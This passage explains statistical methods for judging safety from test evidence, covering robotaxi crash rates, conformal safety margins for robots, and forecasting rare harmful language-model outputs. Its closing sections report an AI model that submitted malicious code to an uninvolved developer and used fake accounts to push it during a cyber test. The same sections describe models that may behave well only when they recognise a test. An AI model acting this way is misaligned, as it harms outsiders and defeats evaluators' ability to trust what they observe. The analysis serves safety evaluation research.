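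The right unit to count depends on the cause of the failure. If the cars are spread over five cities with separate power supplies, 100 days provide 500 city-days of evidence about local blackouts, and the limit falls to 0.6%. If the 100 days are all in summer, they provide no evidence about winter storms. For a fault that arrives with a software update, the unit is the update, and five updates without trouble leave a limit of 45% on the chance that the next one brings such a fault.

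San Francisco has had more such days since the blackout. Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, and the mayor then asked for statewide rules on major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, Waymo temporarily paused its service after several cars got stuck at flooded streets and held up traffic (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

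On 23 November, with more storms on the way, the company stopped all service in the city indefinitely, according to *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026). Stopping avoids the danger, but the fleet then gathers no evidence about driving in storms, so its record applies only to the weather in which it operates.

After the blackout, Waymo added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests for help. The changed system needs new tests, and citywide blackouts are too rare to provide many. A developer can simulate them instead, provided the simulation includes the whole fleet, the remote staff and the delays in their replies.

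### Pooling releases, cities and seasons

Waymo's crash rates combine all its driverless miles, whatever software the cars were running. The company explains that splitting the miles by software version would leave too few crashes in each group, and that recent miles make up most of the total. It assesses the safety of a new release separately, using other tests before the release goes into service.

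The pooled rate describes how the cars have done so far. Using it to predict the next release's crash rate assumes that the release will be about as safe as the average of its predecessors. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles, the new release would have about seven injury crashes in its first 5 million miles instead of three or four, but the pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.68.

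Strigini draws a comparison with airliners. Most large types have had low accident rates, but a regulator has to decide whether a new type will be an exception. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is strict on this point and requires tests of the same software version. It says earlier data are unlikely to be usable for machine-learned parts, because developers cannot explain well enough how those parts work.

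Pooling cities assumes that the mix of cities will stay the same. In the IIHS study, Phoenix supplied 56% of Waymo's miles but only 43% of the human miles. Reweighting the human miles to match Waymo's mix changes the overall reduction only from 68% to 67%, so pooling made little difference there. However, Teoh and colleagues warn that the figure may not hold in a new city. Waymo's record contains no appreciable snow, for example.

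New types of road raise the same problem. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because it has driven relatively few miles on freeways. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Driving more miles on city streets would not show how the cars handle roadworks on a freeway.

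### When older miles still count

Discarding all earlier miles after every change would waste evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a way to give those miles partial weight. Its example is a car that runs the same software in the same city, first in winter and then in summer.

1. The assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most one driving scenario in 10,000.
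2. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.
3. Many probability distributions fit these beliefs. The method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim to be supported, which is that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000.
4. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, that confidence is 84.4%.
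5. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises it to 89.9%.

The 1,000 winter scenarios provide about as much evidence about summer safety as 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot make the assessor any surer that summer driving is at least as safe as winter driving. A clean summer record would add little confidence about winter, since the assessor has no reason to think winter driving is at least as safe as summer driving.

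The same reasoning could apply to a software update, but the developer would need separate grounds for believing the new version is no worse than the old one. A developer can also release an update to a few cars first. Salako and Muhammad describe a method by Bishop and colleagues that expands a deployment in stages, where safe operation at each stage supports the move to the next. Releasing in stages limits the harm from a faulty update, but it is less useful against overload because a small fleet never fills the queue.

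### What crash rates can show

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of US state highway safety offices, responded to the IIHS study by arguing that people should judge these cars on data from millions of miles, not on an isolated incident or a viral video, Smart Cities Dive reported. His argument is strong for ordinary crashes. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about 180 injury crashes, spread over five cities and several years, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. A single shared event would have had to cause about 840 injury crashes to remove the difference, and the whole San Francisco fleet has only about 1,000 cars, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

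Moderate dependence between crashes would not change the conclusion either. If the injury crashes had occurred in groups of five, the larger variance would widen the 95% interval for the reduction to about 76–88%, which is still far from zero.

The average is much less informative about a disaster that has not yet happened. If one faulty update caused injury crashes in 1,000 cars on the same day, Waymo's rate over all 271.3 million miles would rise from 0.67 to about 4.4 per million, above the human rate.

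## Planning around pedestrians who react to the car

A software update that changes how the car drives can also change how pedestrians behave. If the new version brakes later at crossings, some pedestrians will wait where they used to walk, and others will hurry. Their movements are part of the trajectory distribution, so runs of the old version can be a poor guide to the new one, even on the same streets.

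Pedestrians' reactions matter most when a car uses its test runs to decide how much room to leave. The car bases that distance on how pedestrians moved in the tests, but each change to the distance alters how the car drives, and therefore how pedestrians move.

### Turning past errors into a distance

A car that plans around a pedestrian predicts the pedestrian's path and needs an estimate of how wrong the prediction might be. Split conformal prediction computes this estimate from past runs. It is called "split" because the runs used to measure the error must be separate from those used to train the predictor.

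1. Freeze the predictor and the car's plan.
2. Run the plan N times. In each run, record the largest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions at any moment. However long the run, it supplies one number.
3. Sort the N errors from smallest to largest.
4. Choose α, the share of runs in which a pedestrian may stray further than the stated distance. Take the error in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and call it q.
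5. Keep the car at least q, plus any required clearance, from every point on the predicted path at the corresponding time.

The points within q of the predicted path form a tube that moves along with the pedestrian. If the past runs and the next one are exchangeable, the next error is equally likely to take any position among the N + 1 errors. It is therefore at most q with probability at least 1 − α:

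P_(N+1) { next error ≤ q } ≥ 1 − α.

The subscript N + 1 means the probability covers the N recorded runs and the next run together. With N = 500 and α = 0.1, the position is 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, so q is the 451st smallest error.

A developer who collects one set of 500 runs will use the resulting q for many future pedestrians. For that q, the share who stay inside the tube could be 88% or 92%. The formula ensures only that this share averages at least 90% over many repetitions of the whole procedure. If the runs are i.i.d. and the errors have a continuous distribution, the 451st smallest error covers at least 90% of future runs in only about 52% of repetitions.

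The guarantee with two layers controls this risk separately:

P_N { P(next error ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α } ≥ 1 − δ.

Here P_N covers the recorded runs, and the inner P covers only the next one. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues obtain this guarantee by replacing α with the smaller value

ᾱ = α − √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)).

For N = 500, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.0547, so the quantile level 1 − ᾱ rises to about 0.9547. Multiplying this by 500 gives 477.4, which rounds up to 478, so q is the 478th smallest error.

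That is more cautious than necessary, because the square root comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The exact binomial rule, which Vincent and colleagues used for robot costs, gives the 462nd.

| Rule | Error used, out of 500 | Chance that q covers at least 90% of future runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all runs | 451st | 52% |
| Exact binomial | 462nd | 96% |
| Hoeffding | 478th | over 99.99% |

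### Why the measured distance goes out of date

All three rules assume that the next run comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Suppose the car left pedestrians two metres of space in its 500 recorded runs, and the prediction errors from those runs imply that one metre is enough. If the car then takes a more direct route and passes closer, pedestrians who ignored it before may step aside and stray further from their predicted paths than q allows.

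Recording more runs of the old plan would only measure the old distribution more precisely. Runs recorded under the new plan give a new distribution q, and planning with that q produces yet another plan.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a simulated car and pedestrian. The pedestrian walks at 0.5 metres per second and, when the car is close, moves away from it at up to one metre per second. The predictor ignores this reaction and assumes the pedestrian walks straight. In one version of the test, the researchers measured q in runs without interaction, obtained about 0.54 metres and never updated it. Once the car used this distance, nearly every pedestrian left the tube.

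This simulated pedestrian leaves the tube by moving away from the car, so the prediction error does not cause a collision. But the safety guarantee depends on the tube, and without that guarantee the developer has no upper bound on the probability of a collision.

### Carrying the guarantee across an update

The repair is to add a margin for the pedestrians' reaction before using the new plan. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues proceed in rounds.

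1. Start with a distance r large enough that the resulting plan is safe with probability at least 1 − α. The method assumes that the developer knows such a distance.
2. Run the current plan n times with i.i.d. pedestrians and compute q by the rule with two layers.
3. Bound how far any pedestrian's path could move if the car switched to a new plan.
4. Set the new distance r′ to at least q plus this bound.
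5. Compute the plan for r′ and return to step 2.

Step 3 relies on a smoothness assumption known as Lipschitz continuity. Imagine the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, meeting two slightly different cars. If the cars' positions or commands differ by a small amount, the pedestrian's next position may differ by at most a fixed multiple of that amount. A similar limit applies to the car's own motion and to the effect of the pedestrian's current position on the next one. Combining these limits over the whole run gives a constant β such that

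largest change in the pedestrian's path ≤ β × largest change in the car's commands.

Step 4 contains a circular problem of its own, because the change in commands depends on the new plan, which depends on r′. A computer can search for the smallest r′ that works. Alternatively, the developer can assume that changing the distance by one metre changes the car's commands by at most a constant L. Writing κ for βL, the requirement becomes

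r′ ≥ q + κ |r′ − r|.

If κ is below 1, the smallest solution is (q + κr)/(1 + κ) when q is at most r, and (q − κr)/(1 − κ) when q is larger. In a test with simulated quadcopters (small drones with four rotors), the current distance r was 8 metres, the measured error q was 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6. The next distance was therefore (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. Moving straight to 1.31 metres would have ignored any reaction to the new plan. The drone keeps 2.51 metres more than the measured error, which is 0.6 times the 4.18 metres by which the distance fell.

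The distance also increases by more than the measured errors alone would require. For example, with r = 1, q = 1.2 and κ = 0.6, the next distance is 1.5 metres.

If β is valid, the runs in each round are i.i.d. and the plan can keep the required distance, every new plan is safe with probability at least 1 − α, at confidence 1 − δ, even if the distances never converge. Convergence also requires a stable distance, meaning one that equals the true 1 − α quantile of the errors under its own plan. Apart from sampling error, each update multiplies the gap to that distance by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), which is below 1 only if κ is below 1/3. This bound is 0.86 for κ = 0.3 and 3 for κ = 0.6.

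The 95% confidence applies to each round separately. Over 20 rounds the permitted risks of error add up to 100%, so the developer can no longer claim that all 20 plans are safe. To limit the total risk to 5%, the developer would need δ = 0.0025 in each round. With 1,000 runs per round, this moves q from the 939th smallest error to the 955th.

### The car and the quadcopters

In the car test, each round had 1,000 runs with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and the car had to stay at least 0.8 metres from the pedestrian. The distance r shrank from its conservative starting value to about 0.78 metres and stayed there. The car came closer to its goal, while the share of pedestrians inside the tube and the share of safe runs both met the 90% target.

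The added margin was necessary. When the researchers recalibrated every round but set r′ equal to q, almost no pedestrians stayed inside the tube in the early rounds. Coverage recovered only after the distance had settled and successive plans were nearly identical.

In the quadcopter test, one drone flew to a goal among five others, with 200 runs per round. The distance fell from 8 metres to 3.82 after one update and to about 1.02 after five, and the drone's score for progress towards the goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. More than 90% of runs stayed inside the tubes. The constant κ = 0.6 is too large for the convergence theorem, but when the distance is shrinking the factor is only 2κ/(1 + κ), or 0.75, which may be why the distance settled anyway.

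This test is weak evidence that the added margin prevents collisions, because no collisions occurred under any method, including those that ignored the shift. The researchers had trained all the drones together to avoid one another, so changing one drone's plan hardly affected the others. The evaluation also used only 100 new runs per round, which, with no collisions, give an upper limit of 3.0% on the collision probability of any one plan, at 95% confidence.

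### Recalibrating without an added margin

A simpler approach is to keep recalibrating until the distance stops changing. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, do this for simulated vehicles that cross paths. After each round they move the distance most of the way to the newly measured value, which smooths out sudden changes. They prove that the process converges if the sensitivity of the measured distance to the trajectory distribution, multiplied by the sensitivity of the trajectory distribution to the distance, is less than 1.

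The method can compute the next distance without β, but it guarantees safety only for the final, stable plan. Binny and Dixit compared four versions on 200 test runs each. In the table, "outside" means a vehicle was further from its predicted position than the measured distance. The target was at most 15% with two vehicles and 10% with three.

| Method | Collisions, two vehicles | Outside, two vehicles | Collisions, three vehicles | Outside, three vehicles |
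|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added distance | 43.0% | – | 35.2% | – |
| One calibration | 0.0% | 0.3% | 2.3% | 40.4% |
| Repeated calibration | 0.5% | 12.4% | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| Repeated, with predictor retrained | 1.5% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 7.1% |

A single calibration was far too cautious with two vehicles and far too optimistic with three. A developer therefore cannot assume that ignoring people's reactions makes the plan safer, or correct for it with a fixed percentage. With two vehicles, the excess caution also caused deadlocks, and the vehicle reached its goal safely in 90.5% of runs with a single calibration, compared with 96.5% with repeated calibration.

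Without a guarantee for the intermediate rounds, an update can raise the collision rate. With two vehicles and repeated calibration, the rate went from 42.5% to zero after one update, rose to 6.5% after the next, and then fell to 2.5% and 0.5%. Collisions in a simulator do no harm, but on a street the car would have to drive the plan with the 6.5% collision rate to collect data for the next plan.

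A small change between two rounds is also not enough to show that the process has converged. With three vehicles, the distances met the stopping rule after four rounds but started changing again when Binny and Dixit let the process continue. They conclude that the fixed point is unstable in that case. Testing the final plan on a new set of i.i.d. runs would give a valid limit whether or not the process had converged.

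### Errors in the model of the car

The same circular problem can arise without pedestrians. A control barrier function assigns each state a number that is positive or zero where the system is safe. The controller chooses the permitted action closest to the one it would otherwise take, subject to a limit on how fast this number may fall. To apply the limit, it uses a model of how actions move the system and adds a margin for the model's error. But that error depends on the states the controller visits and the actions it takes, which in turn depend on the margin.

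*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) constructs an extreme example. A system starts at a random position x between 0 and 1 and is safe while x is zero or more. The model predicts that a command u moves the system at velocity u, but its actual velocity is −(1 + x)u, in the opposite direction.

The calibration runs use a constant command of −0.3 for two seconds. The model predicts movement towards the boundary, but the system moves away from it, so every run is safe. The 90% quantile of the model error in these runs is 1.34. A controller that uses this value as its margin gives a positive command of at least 0.84, which the model predicts will move the system away from the boundary. The system instead crosses the boundary within 1.2 seconds in every run.

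The repair uses the same rounds as for pedestrians, but β now limits how much the model error can change. In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, a single calibration gave a margin that covered the model error in 66.8% of runs. Recalibrating without an allowance for the update raised this to 87.2%, still below the 90% target, and including the allowance raised it to 99.8%. The controller had no collisions in 500 test runs with any of the three margins, but collided in 73.8% of runs without a margin.

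For a simulated pendulum, the three margins differed by only about 0.2%, and the pendulum stayed stable with each of them. How much an update matters depends on the system, so a developer cannot infer the size of the shift in one task from its size in another.

### Teams of robots

When several robots work together, their errors within one mission can be strongly dependent. In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) therefore count each mission as one sample, so 500 missions with six robots give 500 samples, not 3,000.

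Each mission gets one error score for each type of robot. If every robot must stay within its margin, the score is the largest error among robots of that type. If one of five may exceed it, the score is the fourth smallest error. In the quadcopter test, however, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calibrated a distance for each of the five other drones separately and then used the largest. Each drone then has at most a 10% chance of leaving its tube, but the chance that at least one does could be as high as 50%. Taking the largest error in each run before calibrating would have given the intended 90% guarantee for all five together.

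Cherenson and Panagou also use the exact binomial position, so 500 missions require the 462nd smallest score instead of the 478th. If no new set of margins within the permitted range satisfies the safety condition, the team returns to its initial margins. The method assumes that the initial margins would keep the mission's score for each type of robot within that type's margin with probability at least 1 − α in every round.

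In one simulation, three light and three heavy drones shared a load, and the margins were meant to cover errors in the force each drone applied. Both margins started at 1.5 newtons. After five rounds of 500 missions, the margin had fallen to 0.159 newtons for light drones but only to 1.481 for heavy ones. The margins covered the errors in 99.9% and 96.1% of missions, above the 90% target.

Cherenson and Panagou derived the sensitivity constants for this task from the drones' equations and from stated limits on the force errors. They simulated pairs of missions with identical random conditions but different margins. In every pair, the score changed by less than the constants allowed. They could check this because they had written the equations and could replay the same mission.

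### Whether anyone can know the constants for real people

Even for a simulated pedestrian with known equations, the general formula for β gives an extremely cautious result. The constant grows exponentially with the length of the run. Applied to the simulated car and pedestrian at distances of at least 0.8 metres, the formula gives these values:

| Length of run | Bound on the change in the pedestrian's path if the car's speed changes by 1 metre per second |
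|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.1 metres |
| 2.5 seconds | 13 metres |
| 5 seconds | 190 metres |

The car test lasted five seconds. The pedestrian's reaction never exceeds one metre per second in any direction, so the pedestrian's paths under two different plans could differ by at most 10 metres. With β = 190, κ is below 1/3 only if a one-metre change in the distance alters the car's commanded speed by less than 2 millimetres per second, which is too little for the car to steer around anyone.

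The formula gives no finite value at very small distances. The simulated pedestrian moves directly away from the car, so the direction of the reaction reverses abruptly when the car passes from just left to just right of the pedestrian.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can be too conservative and suggest estimating the constants from data. The developer computes plans for a range of distances, compares the resulting paths, and uses the steepest change found. This estimate may be wrong, and the developer must add the probability of that error to δ. The comparison is easy in a simulator, where the same random seed recreates the same pedestrian, but on a street nobody can observe how one person would have responded to two different cars at the same moment.

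Real pedestrians' decisions can also change abruptly. Suppose a pedestrian crosses if the car is at least three seconds away and waits otherwise. A plan that delays the car's arrival from 2.9 to 3.1 seconds changes this person's path by the width of the road. Any β large enough to cover such a change would make the added margin too large to be useful.

An assumption about the whole population may be more realistic than one about each individual. If different pedestrians need gaps of different lengths, a slightly later arrival changes the decisions of only a few of them. Suppose an update changes the behaviour of at most 2% of pedestrians. The developer can then calibrate for 92% coverage under the old plan and still have at least 90% under the new one. With 500 runs, the exact binomial rule would use the 471st smallest error instead of the 462nd. The 2-point allowance tolerates large changes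 in a few paths, and robot developers make the same kind of allowance for an inaccurate simulator.

Evidence for the 2% still has to come from pedestrians' reactions to both kinds of driving. A developer could assign an old and a new plan at random to similar crossings and compare the errors, which requires trying the new plan. Alternatively, the developer could reweight old runs towards the actions that are more likely under the new plan, but this works only if the car sometimes took those actions under the old plan.

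Once people have encountered the new plan, the developer can calibrate directly on those runs and does not need β. The added margin is useful before then, when the first encounter must be safe. If a safety driver or a closed course can protect the first pedestrians, the developer can test the plan with them. If nobody leaves the tube in 29 i.i.d. encounters, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the chance of leaving it is at most 10%. Volunteers on a closed course may behave differently from people on a street, so the developer also needs evidence that the two groups react similarly.

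Pedestrians can change their behavior as they learn how the cars drive, even if the plan stays the same. If they discover over several months that the cars always stop, they may begin to step out in front of them. Runs collected in the first month would then no longer represent the sixth. Regular recalibration with recent runs would reveal a gradual change of this kind, but each new distance would apply only to people who behave as they did while the developer was measuring it.

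## Predicting a language model's behaviour in real use from tests

Suppose a developer sends a language model 1,000 independent test queries and none of the replies is harmful. The zero-failure bound then gives 95% confidence that the model fails on at most 0.3% of such queries. At that rate, ten million uses could produce about 30,000 harmful replies. Lowering the limit to one expected failure in ten million uses would take about 30 million tests without a harmful reply.

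Testers can get more evidence per test from a language model than from a relay or a car, because they can send it exactly the same query many times. A query that received a harmless reply may still have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such probabilities to forecast what will happen when a model receives far more queries than were tested.

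### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. To estimate it, the tester samples many replies to the query and calculates the share that show the behaviour, so three harmful replies in 1,000 give an estimate of 0.3%. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, the tester can instead multiply the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word.

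Repeated runs of an agent on a benchmark reveal little about tasks outside the benchmark. In predicting a language model's behaviour in real use, repeated runs show how much the risk varies between queries, and the forecast is based on the riskiest ones.

1. Draw m test queries at random and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
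3. Take the ten highest scores. The kth highest is roughly the score that a fraction k/m of all queries reach.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that fraction as a function of the score.
5. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n and convert the score back to a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, shows that the highest values from a wide range of distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which makes the line in step 4 approximately straight.

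Suppose 1% of the test queries have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. A line through these two points divides −ln p by 1.5 for every tenfold increase in the number of queries:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
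| 10 million | 16% |

A developer who sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly see no failures, and so would have no evidence of the results in the later rows.

If a million people each send a query with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, there is a 63% chance of at least one such reply. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast this combined risk as well as the risk from the single riskiest query. They also forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

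### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For most of these tests, they computed the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries and the combined risk of up to 500,000. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The table shows their average errors as factors, converted from a logarithmic scale.

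| Forecast | Typical error, line through the highest scores | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest query | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 6–7 times | 2,000–11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one failure | 20 times | 320 times |

An error of 50 times was usually small in absolute terms because most of these probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error for the riskiest query was below two percentage points. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they can lead a developer to release a model that is not ready.

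A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled at least 100 full replies to each query and counted those that contained a key term for the substance. The prediction for the riskiest query was typically off by a factor of only 1.5. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any query would produce the behaviour in more than half of its replies.

The researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They varied the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. On average, the forecast for the riskiest prompt was off by 5 percentage points. The error was 14 points when no prompt in the test set had made the model choose the harmful option, which is when a developer would really need a forecast. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ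 from what it does as an agent.

None of these forecasts is a guarantee. Without the assumption about the tail, 1,000 i.i.d. queries show only that, with 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of all queries are riskier than the riskiest one in the test. Any estimate of how risky those 0.3% are comes entirely from the extrapolation. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses a rare text format that the safety training did not cover, and the model fails on 90% of such queries. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none of them, in which case the line through the ten highest scores would not reflect them. Ten million uses would include about 200 such queries, and the model would fail on about 180 of them.

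The extrapolation to ten million uses is also longer than any that Jones and colleagues checked. Their deployments were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test, because they needed to know the true answer.

### Users who adapt

The forecast assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test queries from past queries or a small beta test, but they did not study what happens when the distributions differ. They warn that attackers may adjust their queries to the model, and that people may use a more capable model in new ways.

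Adaptive users can raise the risk without making any single query riskier. In the example above, a query with a 1.7% chance of a harmful reply turns up about once in 100,000 random queries. If someone finds that query and posts it online, and 10,000 people each send it once, the model will give about 170 harmful replies. A single user who sends it 100 times has an 81% chance of getting at least one.

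Attackers also rephrase a query after a refusal, so all of one attacker's attempts count as a single trial, as in red-teaming. A limit from such trials applies only to attackers who search as skilfully as those in the test. Jones and colleagues propose also monitoring elicitation probabilities after release, which would update the forecast as queries change.

### When the model can tell a test from real use

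A language model's behaviour can depend on whether its input looks like a test. A test may be recognisable because its prompts are unusually tidy, a simulated website responds oddly, or the task resembles a published benchmark. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

The policy π in the formula for the trajectory distribution is the same in tests and in real use, because the model has the same weights (the numbers set during training). But the starting distribution μ and the environment's responses p differ, and π can give different actions for different inputs.

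Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 2% of real runs but never does so when it sees a cue that occurs only in tests. Even 3 million i.i.d. test runs without a failure would then give an upper limit of 0.0001% on the failure rate, which is correct under test conditions but far too low for real use.

The total variation distance (TV) limits how large this gap can be. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

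TV(P_test, P_use) = max over all events A of |P_test(A) − P_use(A)|.

Failure is one such event, so

P_use(F) ≤ P_test(F) + TV(P_test, P_use).

A developer who knew the distance could add it to the limit from the test runs, like the allowance for an inaccurate robot simulator.

A guessing game can measure the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of test and real trajectories. A coin toss decides which kind a judge sees, and the judge guesses which it was. If the judge answers "test" for every trajectory in a set A and "real" for all others, the answer is right with probability ½ + ½[P_test(A) − P_use(A)]. The best possible judge is therefore right with probability (1 + TV)/2. If that judge is right 50.5% of the time, TV is 0.01, and the model's probability of failure is at most one percentage point higher in use than in tests.

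When the model writes only one reply, the judge needs to see only the input. The same model turns inputs into replies in tests and in real use, so the distance between the trajectory distributions equals the distance between the input distributions. If the inputs are nearly indistinguishable, the model's behaviour cannot differ much, however sensitive the model is to cues.

In practice, the developer never has the best possible judge. If a real judge does well, the distance must be large, but a judge who does badly may have missed a cue that the model picks up. The distance also includes harmless differences. A judge could tell March conversations from June ones by the news they mention, which would put the distance near 100 points even if the model failed equally often in both months.

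The calculation needs a lot of data when failures are rare. Showing that the gap is at most 0.1 percentage points requires showing that the best judge's accuracy is at most 50.05%. Measuring one judge's accuracy that precisely takes roughly 4 million labelled trajectories.

### The AISI replays

An incident in July 2026 showed how much can depend on what a model treats as a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, was giving agents cybersecurity challenges on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious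 case, the model submitted malicious code to an uninvolved developer's project and used fake accounts to press for its approval, but the attack failed.

AISI (2026) followed this up in October with *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. In the technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe how they replayed the case. They stopped the record just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and had the model continue from a summary of its work so far. A simulator without internet access supplied the responses to the model's actions. They added as many as 16 statements to the summary, indicating that the developer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

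Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even when the summary contained all 16 statements. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person once the summary contained about four of the statements. The same model therefore gave reassuring answers to questions despite behaving harmfully in the task. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, never did.

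All 225 replays for each model started from the same incident. To find out whether the behaviour was more general, Järviniemi and colleagues created 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and ran each one two to five times per model. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
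| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Opus 5.5's 300 runs cover only 100 challenges. Counting each challenge once gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 3.0% on the probability that the model attacks in a new challenge of the same kind.

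A low attack rate does not always reflect restraint. When GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, the main reason in its written reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account, so its rate could rise where attacks are easier. For Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, the reason was mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

### Better training or better recognition

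The newer Anthropic models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but their reasoning mentioned much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model stays within its instructions and limits. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic suggests improved training may have contributed to the fall in attacks, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test.

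To test the recognition explanation, suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it recognises a test and otherwise attacks in 60% of runs, as Mythos 5 does. If it recognises the test in a share w of runs, its overall attack rate is 0.6 × (1 − w). For that rate to be 0.3%, w must be 99.5%. For Opus 5, which has a rate of 1%, w must be about 98%.

Some evidence suggests that recognition is less common than that. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a November post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's measurements of its models' internal activity during automated safety audits. These measurements linked an internal sign of being tested to a concrete choice in 35% of transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. If recognition were equally common in AISI's challenges, it could explain only about a third of the fall. But AISI's challenges may be easier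 to recognise than Anthropic's audits, and the measurements may miss some cases.

Other evidence is less favourable to the newer models. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of its own simulated runs of Mythos 5.1. That is 100 times the rate at which the same model tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's challenges. The two tests used different situations and definitions of failure, so neither rate can be taken as the model's overall probability of failure.

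To separate the two explanations, a tester can run the same challenges with different cues, chosen at random, and compare the attack rates:

| Change to the challenge | If training explains the fall | If recognition explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a newer model that the test measures only hacking skill | It still rarely attacks | It attacks more |
| Make the simulated internet more realistic | It still rarely attacks | It attacks more |
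| Tell Mythos 5 that the test measures alignment | It still often attacks | It rarely attacks |

If a newer model's attack rate rose to 10%, a test with 100 new challenges would almost certainly detect it, since the chance of seeing no attacks would be about 0.003%. The results could also fall between the two columns, because training and recognition may both have contributed.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tried this kind of intervention at OpenAI. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was testing changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. A tester who records only whether a model mentions being tested can therefore miss the important fact, which is what the model thinks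 is being tested.

Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often misidentified the purpose of the test. Tests made these models look more dangerous than they were, whereas the risk with the newer Claude models is that tests make them look safer than they are. A developer therefore cannot correct for models recognising tests by making the same adjustment to every result.

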